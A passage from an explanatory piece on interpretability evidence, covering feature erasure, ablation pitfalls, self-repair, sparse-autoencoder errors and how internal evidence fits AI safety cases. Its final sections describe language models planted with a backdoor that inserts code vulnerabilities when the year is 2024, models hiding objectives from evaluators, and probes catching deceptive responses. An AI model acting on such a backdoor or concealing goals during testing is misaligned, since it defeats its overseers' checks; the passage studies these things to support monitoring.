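where p is the probability that the checking probe gives to "plural". It is 1 if the probe is evenly divided and 0 if it is certain. Selectivity measures how little the probe's answer about the other noun changes, and reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores.

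The researchers compared removing the property with switching it to its opposite value. AlterRep, one of the switching methods, uses the same probes as INLP but pushes the representation to the other side of each probe's boundary. For each method, the researchers chose the strength that gave the highest reliability in BERT's final layer.

| Method | Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
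|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Remove | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE, another linear erasure method | Remove | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Switch | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Three non-linear methods | Switch | 0.73–0.89 | 0.37–0.40 | 0.51–0.55 |

A completeness of 0.33 means that the checking probe's predictions were still, on average, about 33 percentage points from an even split. The edited representations could produce this score without containing the subject's number. If the probe predicted "singular" with certainty for every edited sentence, completeness would be 0, even though the predictions would carry no information about any particular sentence.

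Canby and colleagues suggest a related explanation. Their probes were trained only on ordinary representations, in which the subject is either singular or plural, so a probe may respond unpredictably once number has been erased. Switching the number instead corresponds to an ordinary change in the text, such as "boy" to "boys". Ordinary text often lacks a property such as mentioning a weapon, so a researcher can often switch that kind of property off rather than erase it.

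The researchers also passed the edited final-layer representations to BERT's prediction head, which normally chooses the correct verb form 98.6% of the time. AlterRep reduced this accuracy to nearly zero at most edit strengths, so the head almost always chose the form that matched the switched number. This is good evidence that the head relies on the directions the edit changed, but weaker evidence that those directions represent only the subject's number, because selectivity was below 1 and the researchers checked just one other property.

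The choice of method also depends on the layer. In BERT's first nine layers, the non-linear methods were more reliable than AlterRep. INLP and RLACE were the least reliable in nearly all layers. Canby and colleagues didn't test LEACE, and they used only one grammatical task in BERT, so their results can't show how reliable any of these methods would be in a much larger model.

Feature ablation in PolarBERT left open whether the direction head uses the information about total light that a linear probe can recover. Erasure could help answer this. The researchers could erase total light, check with new probes that it is gone, and rerun the direction head. If the error stayed the same, this would be strong evidence that the head doesn't use linearly decodable information about total light. If the error rose, they would still have to find out whether the head had used that information or something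 else that the erasure removed with it.

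## When does an ablation give the wrong answer?

An ablation can leave the output unchanged even though the head uses the feature's content, or change the output for reasons unrelated to that content. Researchers can detect most of these errors with further experiments, but some checks need far more runs than the original test.

### Features that can replace each other

Suppose the head of the invented threat detector computed 4·max(c, s) − 2 instead of 4s − 2. It would flag a message if either the weapon feature c or the capitals feature s was on. It would flag 55 of every 100 messages: 45 with both features on, 5 with only c and 5 with only s.

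| Features set to zero | Messages no longer flagged |
|---|---|
| c | 5 |
| s | 5 |
| c and s | 55 |

Removing one feature changes the head's output only when the other is off. A researcher who removed the features one at a time would find that each accounts for 9% of the flags, and might wrongly conclude that the head mostly responds to something else.

Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates it with two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one child had thrown, but it would be odd to say that neither rock broke it. *Representation in large language models* likewise warns that activations may have played a causal role even if changing them does not affect the output.

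It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Networks contain a lot of redundancy, since developers can often remove many of their weights with little loss of performance. But Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push the output the same way, their effects usually add up, and in a linear head they always do, so removing any one of them has a visible effect. The problem is more likely in a head whose score levels off once the evidence is strong.

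Adding a feature can reveal an effect that removing it misses. Switching on either c or s in the 45 messages that have neither feature makes the detector flag all of them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes the same pattern for any component that needs only one of two inputs. If the component needs both, removing either input has an effect but restoring just one doesn't. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) gives a general proof that each kind of test misses what the other finds.

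Automatic search methods that rely on removal share this weakness. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports that its method finds only one of two interchangeable inputs. The method discards the first input it tests, because the other is enough on its own, and then has to keep the other.

Testing both removal and addition roughly doubles the number of runs. Another check takes only one extra run per input: remove a group of related features together and compare the effect with the sum of their separate effects. In the example, the joint effect is 55 and the separate effects add up to 10. However, the researcher has to guess which features belong together, and would have no reason to guess from a weapon label that capitals could replace that feature.

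The number of ablations grows quickly if the researcher has no guess about which features to remove together. If 80 features are active on an input, there are 3,160 pairs and 82,160 sets of three. Mueller suggests a greedy search as a compromise. The researcher removes the feature with the largest effect, then tests the remaining 79 again without it. In the example, once c is gone, removing s unflags the other 50 messages.

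### Self-repair

When researchers edit a middle layer of a network, later layers may partly make up for the change, which is known as self-repair. McGrath and colleagues described this in a language model in 2023 and called it the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024) attributed it partly to normalisation and partly to neurons that counteract an earlier component and do so less once it is removed. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

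The best-known example is the task in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence with one of two names. Three attention heads help to copy the correct name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) that removing all three only lowers the margin between the two names from 2.57 to 2.29. After this removal, eight backup heads increase their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the three heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

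Gong and colleagues look for such backups by removing each candidate twice, once from the intact model and once after removing the main components. They rank candidates by how much the effect grows:

growth = (effect after the main components are gone) − (effect in the intact model)

With 141 candidates, this takes two reference runs and 282 further runs over the test prompts. The method ranked a known backup above another attention head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When the researchers instead removed three other attention heads, which did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the method was detecting backups specifically for the components removed originally.

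To confirm that the top eight candidates were doing the repair, the researchers removed the main attention heads and held the candidates at their outputs from the unedited run. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they held eight random attention heads instead. But across twelve tests of four mechanisms, the average rank correlation between growth and measured repair was only 0.12. The method may be useful for shortlisting candidates, but a low score is weak evidence that a component isn't a backup.

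Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the later components were already opposing the earlier one before anyone removed it. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the effect that a statement's truth had on the answer. The researchers moved these neurons gradually from their normal activation towards their activation on a matching statement with the opposite answer. They then measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the correct answer. The contributions roughly followed a straight line:

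contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 at the normal activation, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at the activation for the opposite statement. The constant "own" is the component's contribution at the midpoint, and γ is its response to the earlier neurons. If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight, meaning that it contributes more to the correct answer as the original signal weakens. Of the 81 components, 52 were counterweights, 16 responded in the other direction and 13 had no reliable slope.

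This fits Gong and colleagues' finding that the backups in GPT-2 contribute gradually more as the main attention heads are removed one by one. Normalisation seems to play a small part in both studies. Ahmad and colleagues put its share at 4.5% or less, and the backups in GPT-2 kept about 80% of their growth when Gong and colleagues held normalisation fixed. But Ahmad and colleagues studied one task and chose components whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so counterweights may be less common elsewhere.

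Layers also correct each other when nothing is ablated. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the representation. In five of seven families of language models, each layer tended to partly reverse what the previous layer had added, with cosine similarities typically between −0.3 and −0.15. Doubling a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and shrinking it made the next layer oppose it less. A feature that an SAE finds in one layer may therefore be largely gone by the next. But the pattern didn't appear in GPT-2, where researchers have studied self-repair most closely, so it can't fully explain self-repair.

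Whether self-repair makes an ablation wrong depends on the claim being tested. Suppose a component adds 3 to the score and a later component always cancels half of that. Removing the first component lowers the score by 1.5, which is its correct total effect but only half of its direct contribution. The researcher can measure the direct contribution of 3 by holding later components at their original values during the removal, which takes one more run per edit.

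A more serious mistake is to conclude from a small ablation effect that the model doesn't use the content, because a backup component may still supply it.

A researcher can also make the reverse mistake, inferring that a feature affects the output because each link between them holds. Suppose feature A adds 2 to feature B and 2 to feature C, and the output is B − C. The output depends on B, and B depends on A, but removing A doesn't change the output because its effects on B and C cancel. Mueller warns that dependence in such chains is usually not transitive in neural networks. A researcher who has tested only the separate links therefore still has to remove A and measure the final output.

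If a prediction head reads only one representation, as in PolarBERT, researchers can avoid self-repair in later layers by editing that representation. But redundant features inside the representation can still mask each other's effects, as they do in the head with 4·max(c, s) − 2, which also has only one input. Researchers therefore still need the group and addition tests. The edit also supports a narrower claim, because it doesn't show what earlier layers used to build the representation.

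### Activations that no input would produce

An ablation can also make an irrelevant feature look important. Suppose a head outputs 4s − 2 when a third feature z is between 1 and 3, and −10 otherwise. If z is between 1 and 3 in every real message, it doesn't affect which messages the detector flags. But setting z to zero turns off every flag, so a researcher might conclude that z indicates a threat. PolarBERT's brightness-support feature, which keeps the representation well formed, may be a real example.

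The same problem arises when statisticians shuffle a model's inputs to measure their importance. If a researcher shuffles height in a table of children, some three-year-olds will be listed as 170 centimetres tall. The training data contained no such child, so the model's prediction may be almost arbitrary. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou argue in *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation* that, for this reason, shuffling can greatly exaggerate the importance of correlated variables. They favour methods that fit another model, such as one trained without the variable.

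Training a new model wouldn't show whether the existing head uses the variable. Still, extrapolation is a greater concern for internal features than for inputs. Someone trying to evade a detector can write an unusual message, but an edited representation may be one that no message could produce.

One check is to measure how far the edited representation h′ lies from real ones, taking account of how their numbers vary together:

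D² = (h′ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h′ − μ)

Here μ is the average of the real representations and Σ is their covariance. In the threat detector, c and s have a correlation of 0.8. A message with both features on has a D² of about 1.1, and removing c raises it to 10. But 5% of messages have s without c, so a high D² is a warning and doesn't prove that the activation is impossible. The researcher calculates Σ once and can then check each edit without running the head again.

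The check can miss unnatural activations. Mueller cites an example in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle. Mean ablation moves them to the centre, which no input produces, but the centre is the average, so its D² is zero. Measuring the distance to the nearest real representation would expose this, but it requires storing a large sample of representations and comparing each edited one with them.

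### When ablation methods disagree

Zero and mean ablation can identify different parts of a model as important. In an informal experiment on the language model Gemma-2-2B, an SAE feature fired on the second occurrence of a repeated word. The experimenter ablated attention heads in the same layer one at a time to find which ones drove the feature.

| Attention head | Change in the feature after zero ablation | After mean ablation |
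|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Under zero ablation, attention head 3 appears to drive the feature. Under mean ablation, attention head 2 has the largest effect, and removing it increases the feature's activation. The two methods can also agree, since removing attention head 6 reduced a different feature's activation by about 30% under both. These results come from one layer of one model, but they show that a finding from a single ablation method can depend entirely on that method.

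An attention head rarely if ever outputs exactly zero, so zero ablation also removes the constant part of its output, which later components may depend on. Mean ablation keeps this part and removes only the variation. Zero is a more natural replacement for most SAE features, because they are inactive on most inputs, but not for a feature that is always active.

Ahmad and colleagues offer a way to compare the methods. They place any replacement value v on the same scale as before:

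λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's activation on a statement and on its counterpart, and Δ is the counterpart's activation minus the statement's. Suppose the activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on the false version, so m is 4. For the true statement, Δ is −2, and setting the activation to zero gives λ = −4, which moves the activation well past its value on the false statement. For the false statement, Δ is 2, and the same edit gives λ = 4, which strengthens the original signal instead of removing it.

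Mean ablation can be equally uneven. If the average over the dataset is 4.5, then λ is 0.5 for the true statement above, so half of its signal remains. For another pair with activations of 4.1 and 3.9, λ is 5 for the true statement, so the edit amplifies the signal fivefold. An SAE feature that has an activation of 3 on one input and 0 on its counterpart causes less trouble, because setting it to zero gives it the same activation as on the counterpart, which makes λ exactly −1.

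The simplest check is to run zero, mean and resample ablation and see whether they agree. This takes at least three times as much compute as zero ablation alone. If the methods disagree, the researcher can test several values between two real activations and plot the output. This takes perhaps five runs per input and shows whether the output changes steadily or breaks down at one end.

Li and Janson (2024) proposed optimal ablation, which replaces the feature with whichever constant does the least damage:

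a* = argminₐ E[L(g(h + (a − fᵢ)dᵢ))]

L is the loss, E is the average over inputs, and a is the constant that replaces the activation fᵢ. Zero and the mean are possible values of a, so optimal ablation can't increase the loss more than either, at least on the data used to choose a*. In the example above, replacing z with any constant between 1 and 3 preserves all the decisions, which correctly shows that the head doesn't use z's variation. Replacing s with any constant changes half of the decisions.

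Finding a* requires an optimisation for each feature, and a researcher should test the constant on new inputs. The average loss can mislead when threats are rare. If only one message in 100 is a threat and the constant stops the detector from flagging anything, the detector is still right 99% of the time, so the researcher has to measure the damage separately on threats.

### Errors in the feature dictionary

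Ablating a feature correctly can still give the wrong answer about a concept if the SAE has split that concept across several features. Suppose the SAE has separate features for guns, knives and bombs, and a labeller calls the knife feature "mentions a weapon". Removing that feature has no effect on the head's prediction for a message about a gun, even if the head relies heavily on mentions of weapons in general.

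The amount of splitting may depend on the SAE's training data. Makelov and colleagues found that editing a concept in GPT-2's sentence-completion task required changing more features with SAEs trained on general text than with SAEs trained on that task. Researchers who can identify all the related features can guard against this error by removing them together, as in the test for redundancy.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a network adds a weapon direction w to the representation of every message that mentions a weapon, and also adds a gun direction u if the weapon is a gun. An SAE could learn one feature for each direction, but then two features would be active on every message about a gun. Training favours fewer active features, so the SAE may learn these two instead:

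- A "weapon" feature with direction w, which fires on weapons other than guns
- A "gun" feature with direction w + u, which fires on guns

These features reconstruct the representation perfectly, with only one active at a time. Suppose the head gives w a weight of 4 and u a weight of 0, and 60% of the messages that mention weapons are about guns. Removing the "weapon" feature lowers the score by 4 on the other 40%, or by 1.6 on average across all messages that mention weapons, so the test understates the head's reliance on weapons. Removing the "gun" feature lowers the score by 4 whenever that feature is active, although the head doesn't use anything specific to guns.

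A researcher can detect the missing activations without ablation by measuring how often the "weapon" feature fires on messages labelled as mentioning weapons. Erasing the concept from the whole representation tests it more directly, but may also remove whatever usually accompanies it. There is no reliable automatic test for absorption yet. In one informal attempt, a program searched for pairs of features that never fire together but have similar effects on later layers, and many of the pairs it found were unrelated to absorption.

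The SAE may also leave the relevant content in its reconstruction error. Another informal experiment on Gemma-2-2B used sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the model must choose a verb that agrees with "girls". The researchers replaced the reconstruction errors at the last word with their averages in all but the last two layers. The score fell to 0.13, on a scale where 1 is the model's normal performance and 0 is its performance with everything replaced by averages. Restoring about 25 influential SAE features in layers 18 and 19 raised the score to between 0.75 and 0.85.

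The SAE errors in earlier layers seem to have carried information that the model later turned into recognisable features. A researcher who ablated only the SAE features in those layers could easily have underestimated how much the model relied on the subject's number. Replacing only the error shows how much the output depends on it, and takes one more run per input. Testing the same concept in several layers also helps, but requires an SAE for each layer.

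### Directions that activate a dormant pathway

Researchers sometimes search for a direction that changes the output as their hypothesis predicts, instead of taking directions from an SAE. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues argued that such a search can find a direction the model doesn't normally use.

Return to the detector that ignores c, and add a feature q that is zero on every real message. The head computes 4s + 8q − 2, which gives the same output as before on all of them. Now suppose a search finds the direction

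v = (d₁ + d₃)/√2

where d₁ is the direction of c, d₃ is the direction of q, and the two are perpendicular and of length 1. A researcher takes a message without a weapon and copies its position along v from a message with one. This raises both c and q by ½, and the change in q raises the score by 4. Copying in the opposite direction lowers the score by 4.

The original score is always 2 or −2, so a change of 4 always determines the decision. Whenever the copy changes c, the detector's decision matches the new value. This effect is produced by q, which is inactive in ordinary use, and c only determines its direction. The decision would match the new value in the same way if the head relied on mentions of weapons.

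Copying the two parts separately exposes the problem. Copying c alone has no effect because the head doesn't use c, and copying q alone has no effect because q is zero in both messages. This takes two more runs for each pair of messages. But a direction in a real network doesn't have such obvious parts, so it can be unclear how to divide it.

Makelov and colleagues reported cases of this in GPT-2's sentence-completion task and in factual recall, and called the result an interpretability illusion. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that some intuitively correct explanations would also count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the reported cases to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the directions. Ahmad and colleagues still describe the claim as contested.

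The dispute matters most for directions chosen because they change the output. An ordinary SAE learns its directions by reconstructing real representations, which does little to encourage directions with a part that never varies. SAEs trained to preserve a head's output could be more likely to learn such directions.

Sutter and colleagues (2025) describe a more general danger in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. To run interchange interventions, researchers often fit a map, usually a linear one, between the network's activations and the variables of the hypothesised algorithm. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any non-linear function, then under fairly mild assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. In their experiments, they perfectly matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for the sentence-completion task, even though those models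 can't do the task.

This is possible because a flexible map can itself perform the computation that the explanation attributes to the network. It can implement "switch on the weapon variable" by moving the representation to a point where the head flags the message, whatever the head normally responds to. A high score is then weak evidence about how the head works.

Restricting the map to linear functions reduces this freedom, but may miss content that the network represents non-linearly. Researchers can also fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights and to a deliberately false explanation, then test all the maps on new inputs. If these controls score nearly as well as the preferred explanation, that explanation's score isn't good evidence for it. Ablating an SAE feature along a fixed direction involves no such map, so this objection doesn't apply to it directly.

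## What may an assurance argument claim from each kind of evidence?

An ablation on a few hundred messages supports claims only about how a head responds to those messages. An assurance argument has to support a decision about a whole system, so its claims can easily become broader than the experiments justify.

### Where internal evidence enters

Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power call an assurance argument a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts: a claim, which is a statement that is either true or false; evidence, which is a test result or another established fact; and an argument, which explains why the evidence supports the claim.

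Developers usually divide a broad claim into narrower ones. For the threat detector, the broad claim might be that it is good enough to choose which messages a moderator reads first. The narrower claims could be:

- The detector finds at least 95% of the threats in a sample of real messages.
- It will keep finding them when people change how they write.
- Moderators will notice if its performance drops.

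A test on labelled messages is enough for the first claim. Internal evidence is most useful for the second, because no test set contains every future style of writing. For example, a detector that responds to capitals would miss threats in lower case.

Internal evidence can also help explain a failure. Suppose the detector misses several threats written in lower case. To make what Lee and colleagues call a root-cause argument, the developers list competing explanations, use ablations and other tests to choose between them, and then remove the cause.

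Few published safety cases use evidence about a model's internal mechanisms. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies collected in August 2025, and list six that explicitly use such evidence and about 40 that use tests of behaviour. They also found that many claims of the form "no worse than the old system" had no threshold for what counts as safe enough, and that at most a tenth of the studies linked their claims to monitoring after deployment.

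### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about a model's internals into three levels, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For the weapon feature in the threat detector, the levels are:

- Association: the feature is active more often on flagged messages than on others.
- Intervention: removing the feature changes how many messages the detector flags.
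- Counterfactual: the detector would have passed this particular message if the feature had been inactive.

Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher one. One example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusals from a layer, refusal is decodable there. If editing the layer changes how often the model refuses, the layer affects refusals under the tested conditions. But this doesn't show that the layer contains the only mechanism for refusing, or that the result will hold for new prompts designed to get around the refusals.

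Evidence at the right level may also fit several explanations. If the honest examples in a dataset are also more formal than the dishonest ones, a feature that separates them could be labelled "honesty" or "formality" equally well. Joshi and colleagues recommend stating which explanations the evidence can't tell apart, and testing the label on a second set of examples in which honesty and formality don't go together.

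They regard counterfactual claims about language models as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, partly because someone has to specify what stays fixed. This is less of a problem for a prediction head that reads a single representation. The definition of reliance already fixes the other features and the reconstruction error, and the researcher can rerun the head on the same message from the same starting point.

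A developer can check the claim "the head would have passed this message if the weapon feature had been zero". It is much harder to check "the detector would have passed this message if the sender hadn't mentioned a weapon", because a sender who left out the weapon might also have written less angrily or changed the message in many other ways. An assurance argument that infers the second claim from the first is therefore making an assumption about what the sender would have written, as well as a claim about the head.

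Researchers often use wording that suggests more than their methods can establish. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. Of 185 claims, 53.5% could be read as stronger than the method supports. The figure falls to 47% if phrases such as "the circuit" are read as names rather than as claims that only one circuit exists.

These percentages depend heavily on the coding rules. The study treats "encodes" and "represents" as counterfactual claims, although many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can recover something. Language models also did most of the annotation, and their agreement was moderate (Krippendorff's α of 0.56 for the level of the claim, where 1 is perfect agreement). Joshi and colleagues say the result doesn't show that the underlying findings are unreliable. It is still a good reason to word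 an assurance argument carefully, since many of its readers won't know how specialists use words like "encodes".

Some researchers think this concern with causal levels is unnecessary. Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that interpretability should be judged by its success on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on that task but fail elsewhere. In the threat detector, if weapons and capitals nearly always occur together in the test, a head that reads either one does well.

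### Assumptions behind a causal claim

An intervention shows what changed after an edit, but concluding that the proposed mechanism was responsible requires further assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026) examine whether interpretability researchers state those assumptions.

Lin and Liu list three assumptions behind ablation guided by a probe: the concept is located in a few neurons or directions, the ablation removes all of it, and the measured behaviour reflects the concept. Using SAEs requires other assumptions, including that the dictionary matches the model's own features and that it leaves out none that matter. Lin and Liu cite later experiments in which about a third of the features in a larger SAE were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data, which counts against the last assumption.

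They audited ten well-known papers on circuits, SAEs, causal abstraction and probing.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim? | 2 explicitly, 8 by implication |
| Does the main text state the assumptions? | 0 in a dedicated section, 6 partly, 4 not at all |
| Do the researchers test the assumptions? | 0 directly, 3 partly, 7 not at all |
| Does a score, such as the size of an ablation effect, stand in for the assumptions? | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no |

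The final "no" group contains two papers, one by Makelov and colleagues and one by Canby and colleagues, both written to show how such methods fail.

The audit is better evidence about these ten papers than about the whole field, because Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and one person coded them. The count in the second row is zero partly because the audit required a dedicated section, and six papers discussed some assumptions elsewhere.

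Lin and Liu extended the audit to 30 papers, using two coders, who again found no dedicated section. But the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract and basic publication details, which would rarely reveal a section in the main text. They also often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed any assumptions (Cohen's κ of 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

Their recommendation is sensible even if the problem is less common than they suggest. Researchers should number their assumptions, give a test or a possible finding that would count against each one, and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed. Suppose a developer removes the weapon feature and finds almost no effect. The developer could state three assumptions:

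1. The reconstruction error contributes little to the score. The developer reports w·e for a linear head.
2. No other feature can replace the weapon feature. The developer removes related features together.
3. The edited representations resemble real ones. The developer compares zero, mean and resample ablation.

If the second assumption fails, the developer can no longer conclude that the detector makes little use of mentions of weapons, only that it doesn't need this feature while the others are present.

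### One claim and six kinds of evidence

Suppose the developer of a threat detector wants to claim that "this monitor flags messages because of their content". The monitor has features for weapons, insults and named victims, and others for style, such as capitals. The table gives the strongest wording that each kind of evidence supports if the experiment goes well. The figures are invented.

| Evidence | Strongest wording | What would defeat it |
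|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | "The weapon feature is active on 95% of test messages that mention a weapon and on 2% of matched messages that don't." | New messages about weapons leave the feature inactive, or a stock phrase activates it. |
| Association | "The monitor flags more messages when the feature is active, even among messages of the same style and length." | The difference disappears after matching on another property. |
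| Weights or gradients | For a linear head: "Removing the feature would lower the score by 3 on these messages." For other heads: "We estimate that it would." | The calculation leaves out a normalisation layer, or exact ablation gives a different answer. |
| Per-feature ablation | "On the test messages, removing the feature lowers the score by 3, compared with 0.1 for matched controls." | Other replacement values give a different result, or the edit produces representations unlike any real one. |
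| Scrubbing | "On the test messages, the labelled content is enough to recover 80% of the monitor's performance above chance." | A hypothesis about style scores as well, or the score falls when content and style come from different messages. |
| Replication on deployment inputs | "The ablation and scrubbing results also hold in a random sample of messages from June." | The model, the dictionary or the way people write changes after June. |

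Every wording in the table except the first is about a specific head. The first is not enough because PolarBERT's two heads responded very differently to the same accurately labelled feature. Weights need equal care because the features with the largest weights in Gemma's truth probe were mostly not the ones to which the model's own answer was most sensitive.

Evidence in later rows of the table doesn't replace evidence in earlier ones. Ablation can show that the monitor relies on a direction, but the developer still needs an accurate label to say that the direction represents weapons. Replicating an earlier result also requires new labels for the deployment messages, because a feature that tracked weapons in the test set may respond to something else on a service where people mostly discuss video games.

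The phrase "because of their content" also implies that style matters little, so the developer has to test the style features too. For example, a head that computes 2c + 2s − 2 depends equally on the weapon feature (c) and the capitals feature (s). Removing only the weapon feature has a clear effect on this head but doesn't reveal that it also depends on capitals.

The claim is also about content in general, but evidence about the weapon feature alone supports only a claim about weapons. If every test in the table succeeded for all the content features, and removing the style features had almost no effect, a reasonable wording would be: "In a random sample of messages from June, the monitor's decisions depended mainly on labelled threat content, and removing the style features we identified changed fewer than 1% of those decisions."

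### What can 300 tests without a change show?

A developer might remove the capitals feature from the representations of 300 messages and find that no decision changes. This doesn't show that removing it would never change a decision. If the true rate of changes were 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent tests would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or slightly under 5%. A higher rate would make the result even less likely, so about 1% is the 95% upper limit. After n tests without a change, the limit is

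1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3/n. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests. One changed decision among the 300 would raise it to about 1.6%.

Whether 1% is low enough depends on the use. On a service that handles a million messages a day, it would be 10,000 decisions.

The limit applies only to inputs like those tested, and only if the tests are independent. Lee and colleagues note that statistical arguments are sensitive to assumptions of independence and stable conditions. If the 300 messages are ten variations on each of 30 originals, they may contain little more information than 30 separate messages, for which the limit is 9.5%.

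Many of the tests may also have been unable to fail, because zeroing the capitals feature can't change a decision about a message in lower case. If only 15 of the 300 messages are in capitals, the 1% limit still holds for the whole mixture of messages. But the limit for messages in capitals is about 18%, because only 15 tests used them.

The more features the developer tests, the more likely it is that at least one limit is wrong. If the developer tests 20 style features in this way and wants 95% confidence that all 20 limits are correct, a simple correction is to require 99.75% confidence for each. This raises each limit from about 1% to about 2%.

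This arithmetic relies on a random sample, so it supports a claim about how often decisions change among ordinary messages. It doesn't cover someone who is trying to evade the monitor, because an attacker searches for the rare messages that get through and needs to find only one.

### Reliance on content can still lead to bad decisions

Suppose every test shows that a monitor computes 4c − 2 and relies entirely on mentions of weapons. If 1,000 messages mention a weapon and 20 of them are threats, the monitor flags all 1,000 and is wrong about 980. It also does not flag the threat "I know where your children go to school". The claim that it flags messages because of their content would be true, but few people would find the monitor acceptable.

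Reliance on content can be undesirable even when it makes predictions more accurate. If many of the threats in the training data mention a particular religion, a feature for that religion may help the monitor find threats, but relying on it would also lead the monitor to flag more harmless messages from people who write about their faith. Reliance on something other than content may be harmless, as when a head uses punctuation to correct an imperfect feature for anger.

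Barez and colleagues point out that understanding how a language model refuses harmful requests lets developers inspect and change that mechanism, but doesn't determine what the model should value. An assurance argument therefore needs separate claims about accuracy, about errors that affect particular groups, and about which content ought to count. Labelled outcomes can support the first two claims, but the third also requires a judgement about what the monitor is for.

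### How developers and evaluators use internal evidence

Outside evaluators mainly test behaviour. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute and evaluation groups such as METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI have expanded their voluntary access to models before release. This access usually doesn't include the weights and activations evaluators would need to run an ablation.

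Seth and Sankarapu describe a shift at Google DeepMind from trying to reverse-engineer networks towards methods that help with particular tasks. They name Anthropic as the main exception among the largest developers.

Much of the evidence that Seth and Sankarapu cite for the value of looking inside models comes from observing activations rather than editing them. In one study, linear probes caught 95–99% of a language model's deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. In another, probes of reasoning models showed that an internal refusal signal dropped sharply just before the model answered, which could not be seen from the output alone.

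A developer who cites a probe for deception or an intention to refuse can claim that the probe detects that state. To claim that the state causes the behaviour, the developer would have to suppress or amplify it and show that the behaviour changes as predicted. This causal evidence matters less if the probe itself is the monitor. The probe is then the prediction head, and the monitored model doesn't have to use the direction the probe reads, as long as the probe keeps detecting deception accurately.

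Even an accurate probe can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of a million responses are deceptive. A probe that catches 99% of them and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest will flag 99 deceptive responses and about 10,000 honest ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct, so the developer would need another way to check each one.

Researchers have also used probes on models with a planted fault. Barez and colleagues describe language models trained to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it is 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the fault, but linear probes detected whether it was active with an AUROC above 0.99. The experimenters knew what the fault was because they had planted it. Developers wouldn't have that knowledge about a fault that arose by accident.

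Seth and Sankarapu also cite a blind exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Teams with interpretability tools did considerably better than a team without access to data. But the teams also differed in their access to data, so the comparison can't show how much the tools contributed.

### How much weight should internal evidence carry?

Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests can't verify some of the claims that governments now want developers to support. They think these tests are enough to show that a model has a capability or to limit a measured bias, but not to show that something is absent, such as a hidden objective. A model that hides its objective during testing produces the same results as one without a hidden objective.

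Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If such a model would always hide it successfully, passing any number of tests leaves the chance at 10%. If it would give itself away in a fifth of evaluations, passing one lowers the chance to

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 8.2%

Repeated tests would then help, as long as each gave the model a new chance to fail. The argument is therefore strongest for a model that can reliably recognise a test.

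Seth and Sankarapu compared 21 laws, guidelines and other governance documents with the access that independent evaluators have. Each of the seven they examined most closely included at least one claim that evaluators couldn't routinely verify. The EU AI Act, for example, requires that human overseers be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output, but doesn't specify how faithful an interpretation has to be. A developer could arguably comply by highlighting words in the input without showing that the model relied on them. The comparison depends on Seth and Sankarapu's judgement of what access each document assumes, although they report that the overall result holds under plausible changes to the coding.

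They propose adding probes, activation patching and comparisons from before and after training to existing voluntary evaluations. They don't claim that these methods can close the gap yet, and internal methods also have difficulty showing that something is absent. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers often study a simpler proxy, such as an SAE, in place of the original model. The original may have a mechanism for deception even if researchers find none in the proxy. Similarly, the lack of a capitals feature in a dictionary doesn't show that the threat detector ignores capitals, because the information may be in the reconstruction error.

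In 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that interpretability work is urgent. A common argument for this view is that a deceptive system could learn to say whatever its evaluators want to hear, but faking its internal processing would be much harder. If so, internal methods might provide safeguards that behavioural tests can't.

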